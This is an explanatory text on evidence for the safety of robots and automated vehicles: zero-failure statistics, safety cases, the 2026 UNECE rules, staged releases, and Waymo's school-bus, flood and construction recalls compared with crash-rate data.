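Most studies are also short. Each person spent about half an hour teaching the Fetch arm and then watched a few reaches. Kanda and colleagues (2004), in *Interactive Robots as Social Partners and Peer Tutors for Children*, left two robots in a Japanese primary school for 18 days. The children interacted with them often in the first week but much less in the second. In a one-day study, researchers would have mistaken the effect of the robots' novelty for lasting interest.

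The change can reduce safety. Suppose people leave 1.2 m between themselves and a mobile robot on the first day, but only 0.5 m by the third week. If the robot needs 0.7 m to stop, a one-day study will find no problem, but the collision rate will rise as people move closer, even though the robot hasn't changed.

People may also learn to exploit a cautious robot. Once office workers notice that a delivery robot always yields, they have no reason to let it pass. An objective that seemed well balanced in the first week can then leave the robot stuck at the lift by the fourth. But adaptation can also help, as it seems to have done in the *Overcooked* study.

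Developers can measure these changes by inviting the same volunteers back for several sessions and plotting distance, delay and perceived safety for each session instead of averaging across sessions. They should keep the software fixed throughout. If the robot also learns from each person's corrections, a shrinking distance could mean that the person has grown bolder or that the robot has learned to come closer. To find out which, developers can have some volunteers work with a copy of the robot that doesn't learn.

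## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

Suppose the volunteers return for several sessions and the arm completes 60 handovers without hurting anyone. The developer must then decide whether to sell it, but 60 trials without an injury are much weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

### What a clean record proves

If the arm hurts someone with probability p on each handover, and the handovers are independent, the chance of n harmless ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the p that makes this chance 5% and treat it as an upper limit, because an arm with a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. Beyond about 30 trials, the limit is very close to

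p = 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For 60 handovers the limit is 5%, so the test can't rule out that an arm handing over 200 cups a day would hurt ten people a day.

Sixty handovers may also amount to far fewer than 60 independent trials. If six volunteers took ten cups each, and the danger depends mainly on how a person reaches for the cup, the effective sample size is six. The exact version of the calculation then gives an upper limit of 39% on the share of people for whom the handover would be dangerous.

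Developers can also mislead themselves by starting the count again after each failure. Suppose the arm hurts someone in 5% of handovers and none of the team's fixes makes any difference. Each attempt at 60 clean handovers has a 4.6% chance of succeeding, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 38%. A report that mentions only the final 60 would hide this, so the team should publish the failed attempts too.

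### How many miles a car would need

The same rule works for cars if each mile counts as a trial. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND Corporation, applies it to the US rate of about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a developer needs about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

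Driving that many miles looked hopeless in 2016, but large fleets have made it more feasible. Waymo had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover about 275 million miles in two and a half years.

Requiring 275 million miles without a death would still be a poor test, because it would often fail cars that are safer than human drivers. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would pass only 5% of the time, a car twice as safe 22%, and a car ten times as safe 74%. A single death, even one that no driver could have prevented, raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. A developer would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20%.

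Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the same claim about injuries. Developers can cover that distance fairly quickly. But a good injury record is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a car could avoid nearly all the low-speed collisions that cause minor injuries and still have a rare fault at motorway speed.

### Why an update weakens the old miles

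All these calculations assume that the same software drove every mile. In practice, developers change the software every few weeks. If the fleet of 3,000 gets a new version every six weeks, each version drives about 12.6 million miles. Even with no deaths over those miles, the upper bound on that version's death rate would be about 24 per 100 million miles, or 22 times the human rate.

If an update changes only how a car parks, the motorway miles it drove before the update still count as evidence. Retraining the learned objective can make more of the earlier evidence out of date, because a small change in the weight on progress can alter every merge, overtake and left turn. According to a UN paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining produces a new version that engineers must validate and verify again and assessors must reassess. The paper also states that regulated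 safety systems do not learn while on the road.

Developers usually connect a new version's record to the old version's by running both through the same simulated scenes. If the new version does at least as well in every scene, they argue that the old version's record also applies to it. The argument is reasonable, but its conclusion about real-world driving depends on how accurately the simulation models people.

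### A safety case for the merging car

No single test is enough, so developers combine their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides a main claim into sub-claims, each with its own evidence. A good safety case also lists what would defeat each sub-claim, so reviewers know what to look for.

The main claim for the merging car might be that it can join the motorway at four named junctions, in daylight and dry weather, without unreasonable risk to anyone.

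| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The objective ranks merges as careful people would | Scores for parking, merging and crashing; answers to a short driving test | A high-scoring merge that nearly everyone would reject |
| The policy rarely crashes in foreseeable traffic | Weighted simulations that estimate one crash per million merges | A kind of traffic that the simulations left out |
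| The simulated results hold for the physical car | Paired trials on a track | A physical failure that simulation missed |
| The safety layer blocks merges into small gaps | Track tests of its sensors and brakes; a log of its interventions | One fault that blinds the policy and the layer together |
| Other drivers don't have to brake hard | Supervised driving at the four junctions | A near miss that the team can't explain |
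| The car doesn't hold up traffic | Timely merges, compared with human drivers on the same slip roads | Queues behind the car at rush hour |

The sub-claims depend on one another, and doubt about one can swamp the precision of another. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulated drivers are badly unrealistic, in which case the true crash rate is one in 1,000. The average over both possibilities is

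0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 11 per million

This figure is 11 times the estimate in the table, and nearly all of it comes from the reviewer's doubt. Running another billion simulations wouldn't help, so the team would do better to spend the money checking how real lorry drivers respond when the car pulls out.

### Where a learned objective leaves the case weakest

The first row of the table is the hardest to support. Testers can measure a car's brakes against a specified stopping distance, but there is no written standard for trading gap against progress. The evidence for the objective is therefore mostly people's judgements about merges that somebody chose to show them, which is also the kind of data used to train it. Such evidence can miss failures. The feeding robot's reward correctly predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons, but the robot still moved the spoon behind the patient's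 head.

This matters most in situations that nobody tested. The other rows cover traffic that testers simulated, staged or met on the road. In untested traffic, the safety layer may still prevent a collision, but the car's choices depend on whether its objective is still correct. If the objective is only implicit, the first row has almost no evidence of its own, so the developer can't cite a correct objective as a reason to expect sensible choices in new situations.

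A developer can make the safety case stronger by claiming less. The developer can assume that the learned objective is wrong in places and rely on the safety layer to prevent crashes, although that layer covers only the harms it has rules for. The developer can also narrow the operating domain, since a vehicle limited to four junctions in daylight meets far fewer unexpected situations than one allowed on every motorway in the country. A careful developer would probably do both and state in the safety case that whether the objective is correct remains an open question.

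### The UN rules of June 2026

International rules for automated cars now centre on safety cases. The vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted these rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that its automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the vehicle's life. UN News adds that these procedures must be audited and that each vehicle must store safety data for later investigation.

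After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report dangerous events to the authorities. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's reading of the January draft, explains that manufacturers should use what they learn to revise their list of hazards. The monitoring team can use the defeating conditions in a safety case to decide which events to look for.

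The forum put these requirements into two separate instruments, which have different legal effects.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Effect | Countries that apply it can approve a vehicle type and recognise one another's approvals | Each country decides how much to put into its own law |
| Date | In force around 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object | Established by the vote, with no common date for national laws |

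UN News and Connected Automated Driving both expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. But the United Nations (2026) issued formal notice of Regulation 185 on 30 July, giving countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect on adoption unless more than one-fifth of the countries object.

The global technical regulation has no effect in a country until that country acts on it. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement starts its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, or gives notice of why it can't. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, whereas European authorities must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with a possible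 chapter on safety cases, and plans to take comments until at least July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

China has moved faster. It published a mandatory national standard on the same day as the UN notice. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative said at a UNECE session in January that the country's rules build on the global draft but add more detailed provisions.

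### What the rules demand of simulation

Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to justify the simulations they use as evidence. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main paragraphs. The manufacturer must document how it generates scenarios and show that they include normal driving, critical situations and system failures. For the merging car, these could be a wide gap in light traffic, a lorry that closes the gap, and a rear sensor that fails halfway through the merge.

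The safety case must also explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (ODD stands for operational design domain). Assessors then check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough of that domain to support the claims. A gap in one kind of test is acceptable if another kind fills it.

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, overstates the paragraphs it quotes when it summarizes them as "miles driven is not evidence." Those paragraphs count real-world testing as one of the three kinds of evidence. They support the narrower point that a manufacturer can't just report a large number of miles without showing what conditions the car met.

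Even with complete coverage, a simulation can predict a crash rate that is far too low. A team could, for example, simulate every combination of speed, gap and weather, but with drivers who always brake in time. The rules therefore also require manufacturers to show that their virtual tools are credible. According to Sidley, manufacturers must understand the limits of their simulations, and authorities can ask for demonstrations or extra tests. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the draft guidance that accompanies the rules, explains how to assess credibility and run confirmatory tests, without adding new obligations.

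For a learned objective, the most useful demonstration would let the assessor choose some of the paired trials. A manufacturer that has tuned its simulator on lane changes could easily show good agreement between simulated and real results for them. An assessor has a much better test if they ask for ten merges in front of a lorry and get the simulator's predictions before anyone drives them.

### Whether the rules cover learned components

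The same requirements apply however a manufacturer builds the system, so a car with a learned objective needs a safety case like any other. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, calls this approach technology neutral in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The draft did include a statement on the use of AI, and the title of CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025) indicates that the two industry groups wanted to clarify it.

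Regulators are still discussing whether learned systems need their own requirements. In October 2026 Japan proposed a review of *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. GlobalAutoRegs' summary lists three concerns about these systems: people can't see how they make decisions, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may not be able to find the cause of an accident. An examiner faces the same difficulties with any implicit objective.

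The Netherlands has proposed a different solution, in which authorities would check how a company manages its AI rather than test the AI itself. The company would need procedures for training data, model development, validation and model changes. These checks could catch mistakes such as unknowingly retraining an objective on bad labels, but they wouldn't by themselves show that the car merges well. The proposal also aims to avoid requiring new approval each time a model changes, which seems risky when the change affects the objective.

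New requirements will take time. Under its mandate, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the working group has until January 2029 to complete final drafts of the next amendments.

### Arguments or pass marks

The rules leave a lot to judgement. In March 2026 the working group's Japanese co-chair told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's example from the draft is "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", which sets a clear aim but no number for a tester to check.

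Supporters argue that fixed tests can't suit every vehicle. The UN Regulation covers everything from buses and heavy lorries to small four-wheeled vehicles, and a merging test designed for a lorry would be useless for a shuttle that never leaves a town centre. Developers could also tune their vehicles to pass a published list of tests. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

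Critics reply that the company chooses the claims, the evidence and the coverage targets, and has an incentive to choose ones it can meet. Two companies could also set very different standards for the same road. Aviation provides an example of a bad safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe.

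A British paper from September 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identified requirements in UN Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. A manufacturer could therefore pass the assessment even though some requirements were never checked.

Critics usually ask for fixed tests, numerical pass marks or independent assessors. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles go some way towards this by setting parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging results from virtual tools. Fixed tests are good at exposing an obviously bad car and make it harder to hide a weakness in a long document. But because the tests aren't a random sample of traffic, passing 50 of them doesn't put an upper limit of 3/50 on a car's failure rate.

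Compulsory tests and safety cases work better together. A short list of tests could set a minimum, while a safety case covers the rest of the operating domain. The assessor should be free to change details of the tests, such as the lorry's speed, so that developers can't train for one exact scene. The assessor's independence probably matters more than the pass marks, since the assessor's main job is to look for defeating conditions that a hopeful development team has overlooked.

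### Robots at work and at home

Workplace robot arms already have fixed limits on separation distance and contact force, the kind of limits that critics want for cars. An integrator can check them in the actual work cell, with the same table, tools and staff. These checks show whether the arm can stop or touch someone without hurting them, but not whether its learned objective makes it work well with people or keeps them waiting for every cup.

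Outside assessment is less common for these machines. In the European Union, manufacturers can declare most machinery safe themselves. Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions depend on self-evolving software that uses machine learning. A robot arm with a learned objective and a conventional laser scanner seems to fall outside that requirement, because the scanner triggers the safety stop and the learned part only controls how the arm moves. Leaving such arms out makes sense for collision safety, but it means the objective gets no independent check.

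Home robots are harder to show safe because no integrator visits to assess each home, and a toddler may be sitting on the floor. The University of York has published a method for building safety cases for autonomous systems, and lists homes alongside driving and medicine as settings that need them. But a developer who tests a robot in 60 randomly chosen homes without trouble can conclude only that fewer than about 5% of homes are likely to have a problem, which could still mean 500 homes if 10,000 people buy one.

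A home robot's developer can reduce the risk by limiting what the robot does. A robot that carries light, cold objects slowly needs a much less demanding safety case than one that handles knives and hot drinks. The developer can add tasks later, as evidence from the first homes comes in.

### Releasing in stages

Cars need a similar approach, since no amount of testing before release will rule out every rare failure. The developer releases a few vehicles in a small area and states in advance what results would justify adding more or withdrawing them.

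*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo decides that its cars are ready. The company examines the vehicle hardware, the driving behaviour and operations such as how staff respond to an incident. It reviews the results for one operating domain at a time, then applies engineering judgement to the risks of that domain. This process is sensible, and it accounts for the fact that readiness in Phoenix doesn't imply readiness in San Francisco. But the document doesn't give numerical pass marks, so an outsider can't repeat the decision or tell how close it was.

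A release plan for the merging car could state them. Suppose the developer starts with 20 cars at the four junctions, each making 50 merges a day. The first stage lasts 50,000 merges, or 50 days.

| Measure | Expand if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions the car caused | None | Any |
| Drivers behind who had to brake harder than 3 m/s² | About 50, as simulation predicted | More than 80 |
| Merges completed in time | At least 90% | Below 75% |
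| Merges blocked by the safety layer | No more often than in supervised driving | More than twice as often |

Results between the two columns mean that the developer keeps the fleet at its current size and investigates.

This first stage can't confirm the estimate of one crash per million merges. With no collisions in 50,000 merges, the upper limit on the crash rate is still 60 per million. But it can quickly show if the safety case is badly wrong. If the true rate is one crash in 1,000 merges, the 20 cars will cause their first collision after about a day and the developer will stop. A fleet of 2,000 cars would cause about 100 collisions on its first day.

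Hard braking gives an earlier warning because it is much more common than a crash. If simulation predicts 50 cases, chance should move the count by only about seven either way, so 80 cases are strong evidence that real drivers don't respond as the simulated ones did. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested such warning signs on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a crash and a stretch of normal driving, each chosen at random, comparing the distance to the vehicle ahead would identify the crash about 88% of the time, and comparing the time to collision would do so about 83% of the time. The link between these measures and crashes could be weaker for automated cars, which may follow closely but react faster than people.

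If the first stage goes well, the developer should change one condition at a time. Adding night driving, rain and a new city together makes it hard to tell which one caused a rise in hard braking. The developer should also restart the count of merges for each new version of the objective, even if the junctions stay the same.

Before the release, the team should decide who can order a withdrawal, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on expansion. It should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall. If that version has the same fault, the developer has to close the affected junctions to the cars until it has fixed the fault and repeated the tests that the fix affects.

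## What road use has shown that earlier tests missed

Waymo's driving system had covered more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but two months later its cars were driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo changed the software that November. A year later, NHTSA was investigating again because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the change.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

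When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers must stop until the signals go off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one of these buses, then drove around its front and down its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had probably happened already.

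Waymo's engineers identified a cause that month. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Some cars waiting for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on to let it through.

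Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, the Austin Independent School District (ISD) complained that the violations were continuing. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) reports 19 since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road for the roughly eight hours a day when school buses run.

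Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars may have had the old software until 17 November. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

Education Week (2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 school-bus violations by Waymo's cars by the time a second federal agency began investigating on 23 January. That is four more in about six weeks of school. At the rate of 1.5 a week that the district reported in November, there would have been about nine, and chance alone would produce four or fewer about one time in 18. If Waymo's cars met as many buses as before, the fix probably helped, but it didn't end the violations.

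### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The second agency was the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but doesn't regulate. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January.

An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on the other side of the road. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

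In this case the human part of the system failed, because a person gave the car false information after it had correctly stopped. The car's perception system may also have contributed, since the car requested help identifying signals that were plainly on.

A test of the software alone would miss violations caused by a remote worker's wrong answer. Suppose the cars ask for help at one stopped bus in 20, and remote workers wrongly answer "no" once in 200 answers. One encounter in 4,000 would then end in a violation even if the software made no other mistakes. Waymo could prevent remote workers from sending a car past a bus while the car's cameras detect a stop arm, but a false detection might then leave the car stuck.

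Remote workers can also be slow to answer. Waymo told California regulators that its cars sometimes request confirmation at traffic lights that have lost power, and wait until they get it. During a blackout in December 2025, the cars sent far more requests than usual and response times rose. Tests should therefore include remote workers, on busy days as well as quiet ones.

### What outsiders know about the fix

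Waymo approved the fix on 30 October and began installing it six days later, "following successful validation". The recall report doesn't describe the test scenes, the number of runs or the pass mark. An outsider can't tell whether Waymo had simulated school buses before the September release or, if it did, whether it had simulated them badly.

According to the recall report, Waymo changed the software so that a car no longer prioritizes getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped for it. The earlier priorities were wrong, so the fault was at least partly in the objective. But Waymo doesn't explain whether an engineer wrote those priorities or the software learned them from people, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the faulty objective was learned.

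The cars already had the features for making way, but those features caused this behaviour only after Waymo changed the predictions. The robot that ranked dropping a cup above putting it on the table had a similar hidden fault, which did no harm as long as the person had a free hand. A team that retests priorities only when it changes the objective would miss both faults.

In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo for all its relevant tests and simulations, the measures it had used, and the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) also asks which software version each car was running at the time of its incident. That would show whether the mid-November violations came from cars without the fix.

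NHTSA opened a new recall query covering 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query isn't a finding that the fix failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

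Without that number, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the following year contained roughly 35 weeks of school. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after, most would have come after it, even though the rate fell from 2.2 a week to 0.9. That would be an improvement, but still unacceptable for a company that had told a school district the problem was solved.

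Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but a violation doesn't always lead to a citation. Nobody cited Waymo for the first known incident, which the company found through its own monitoring. Detection also varies by city. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see the car.

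### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports that the flood swept the car into a creek. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

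The car had detected the water, so the fault was probably in what it did next. Its objective may have put too little weight on the danger, or its developers may never have tested deep water on a fast road. The recall report doesn't settle this. Waymo first narrowed the operating domain, using weather controls and changed maps to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. This rules out some trips in heavy rain, but Waymo could do it the same day, before it had a permanent fix.

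Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles over motorway roadworks. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and resumed motorway trips on 25 June.

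In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the failures to putting too much priority on avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The fault could therefore be in the objective, in perception or in both, and the fix addresses both. The April changes evidently didn't prepare the cars for the cones in May, which is a good reason to test a fix on scenes that differ from the original failure. The seven cars that failed on the same day shared the same software, so a single fault could have caused all seven failures.

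### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind another vehicle. She had minor injuries. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

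Waymo said that the car immediately detected the person it hit and slowed to under 6 mph before contact (Shepardson, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). If so, perception was probably not the main problem, which leaves the question of whether the car should have been going more slowly before she appeared.

Braking equally hard over the same distance always reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. Here that amount was at least

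17² − 6² = 253

so a car travelling at less than √253, or 15.9 mph, would have stopped in time. A car still at 15 mph would have avoided the girl if it had begun braking at the same point. Driving 200 m at 15 mph instead of 17 mph takes about three and a half seconds longer, which seems a small price outside a school at drop-off time.

This calculation doesn't prove that the car was at fault, since the car was travelling well under the speed limit. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car showed appropriate caution given the time and place. If it didn't, the cause could be an objective that undervalued caution, or a training set with too few examples of children running out between parked cars.

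NHTSA asked Waymo about its tests and simulations in this case too. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions, but the spaces for the answers are blank. Public records rarely show whether a learned objective was at fault in an incident or what simulations the company had run beforehand.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo also has a very good crash record. It claims about a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over the same distance, and its chief safety officer has claimed a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo (2025) publishes the data behind its comparisons, including miles by location, crashes matched to NHTSA's reports, and human benchmarks.

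Comparing automated vehicles' crash rates fairly with those of human drivers is difficult because people report fewer than half of all crashes to the police, while companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA until June 2025. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, have published peer-reviewed comparisons that deal with this in two ways. As Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger explain in *Rise of the machines* (2026), one is to add an estimate of unreported crashes. The other is to compare only crashes that people usually report, such as those with serious injuries or an airbag deployment, which is more reliable but leaves far fewer crashes to count. Di Lillo and colleagues used insurance claims instead.

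An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study by Teoh and colleagues, which had not yet been peer reviewed, provides an independent check. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had been ordinary. They counted 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, and compared these with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same areas. The table gives crashes per million miles, excluding motorways.

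| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result comes from only two Waymo crashes, too few to show much. The overall reduction is much more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Driving in safer cities doesn't explain it, because at each city's human crash rate, Waymo's miles there would have produced about 190 crashes in total, three times the actual number.

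The evidence is weaker for the most serious crashes. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance, so a car as dangerous as a human driver would have none about a third of the time. One Waymo crash involved a pedestrian. The confidence interval for the pedestrian comparison runs from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it, which is too wide to confirm or refute a claim of 12 times fewer crashes.

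Injury rates also favour Waymo because its cars often drive empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car. Empty cars do reduce injuries, but not through better driving, and the benefit could disappear if they add a lot of traffic.

Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than the human average doesn't make a car "safe". IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that other companies don't have to publish their mileage. Without it, researchers can't make the same comparison for companies such as Avride, whose crashes NHTSA is also investigating.

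The study also ended in December 2024, eight months before the release that led to the school bus violations. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, asked whether the fault was old, in which case Waymo had failed to notice or fix it, or new, in which case the earlier miles were driven by different software. The recall report supports the view that the fault was new, although the features for making way were older.

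### How a low crash rate can hide a repeated fault

Crash rates miss violations that don't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour described in its school bus recall, so those violations would not have changed its crash rate.

Even if some of the passes of stopped school buses had caused crashes, the overall crash rate would barely have changed. At the IIHS rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week has about 2.6 police-reportable crashes a week. Suppose its cars pass 1.5 stopped school buses a week and hit a child in one of every 100 passes. That would add 0.015 crashes a week and raise the rate by 0.6%. The fleet would still have 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, but over a 36-week school year it would hit about one child every two years. A developer needs a separate measure for school buses to notice the problem.

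The right measure is violations per stopped bus. Waymo says its cars do better than human drivers, while Koopman roughly estimates that they do perhaps ten times worse. Checking either claim requires the number of buses the cars have encountered, which is one of the figures NHTSA requested.

Koopman also argues that a person who broke school bus rules dozens of times would probably lose their licence. The comparison is a little unfair, because Waymo's fleet drives as far each week as several thousand people do. But those people don't all make the same mistake for the same reason, while the fleet's shared software can repeat an error wherever the same situation arises. Shared software also means that one good fix can remove the error from every car at once.

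Waymo could have kept most of the benefit of its service while it worked on the fault, either by putting safety drivers in the cars or by using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses, as Koopman suggests. Some defenders of automated cars argue that a few rare faults are worth accepting if the cars prevent many more injuries overall. That argument would be strong if Waymo's only choices had been to run its whole service or shut it down.

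### Checking a fix

Some fixes do satisfy the regulator. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed a 14-month investigation after two recalls and a review of the data. A developer can make a fix more likely to keep working by checking it in stages. The table applies these stages to the school bus fault.

| Stage | What the team does | The fix needs more work if |
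|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Rebuilds the recorded incidents in simulation and runs the old and new software | The new software still passes the bus |
| Vary | Changes the bus's position, the traffic and the remote worker's answer | The car passes the bus in any plausible scene |
| Confirm | Parks a real bus on a track, with dummies and real remote workers | The car or a remote worker misreads the signals |
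| Set a target | Chooses the highest acceptable rate of violations per stopped bus | The simulated or track results exceed it |
| Monitor | Logs every stopped bus the fleet meets after release | The real rate exceeds the target |

The team should first run the old software in the simulation. If it waits properly for the simulated bus, the simulation lacks whatever caused the real failure, and a good result from the new software would not show that the problem is fixed. To reproduce this failure, the simulator would have to include the changed predictions that made the cars drive on.

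The team can draw useful variations from NHTSA's questions, which cover buses that are about to load passengers, loading them or just finishing, as well as any bus with its stop arm out. It can also use adaptive stress testing to find the most likely scene that causes a violation. The team should check for new problems as well. A car that never makes way for a bus might also block an ambulance, and a car that waits long after the stop arm has folded away will hold up traffic.

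The target determines how long the team has to monitor the cars. Suppose the old software passed one stopped bus in 500, and the target is one in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, 1,500 encounters without a violation would show that the new software is better than the old, and 30,000 would show that it meets the target. If the fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses each school day, the team would know in a day and a half that the fix had helped, but would need six weeks to know that it had met the target.

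Installing a fix gradually can allow an earlier comparison. Between 5 and 17 November, some of Waymo's cars had the fix and others didn't. If the two groups met similar buses on similar roads, the difference in their violation rates would show how much the fix helped.

Monitoring should combine the cars' own recordings with an independent source, such as the cameras on Austin's school buses. A car that fails to recognise a stop arm may not log the encounter, but the bus camera would record it. The team should also keep the failed scenes and test every later release on them, because a change to another part of the software can bring the fault back.

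### Robots at work and at home

Very little comparable public data exists on robots in workplaces and homes. The IIHS comparison needed crash reports that companies had to file, mileage that Waymo chose to publish and police records for human drivers. A similar study of robot arms would need the number of handovers and injuries, and the injury rate when people do the same job.

American employers must report work-related deaths, amputations and hospital admissions to OSHA, but not most bruises or near misses. Injury reports also don't have to include the robot's software version or indicate whether its objective was learned.

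Hours of operation don't provide the missing evidence. Even if Agility's Digit robots had injured nobody in their 65,000 hours behind barriers, the injury rate could still be as high as about one per 22,000 hours, or one every 11 years of full-time work.

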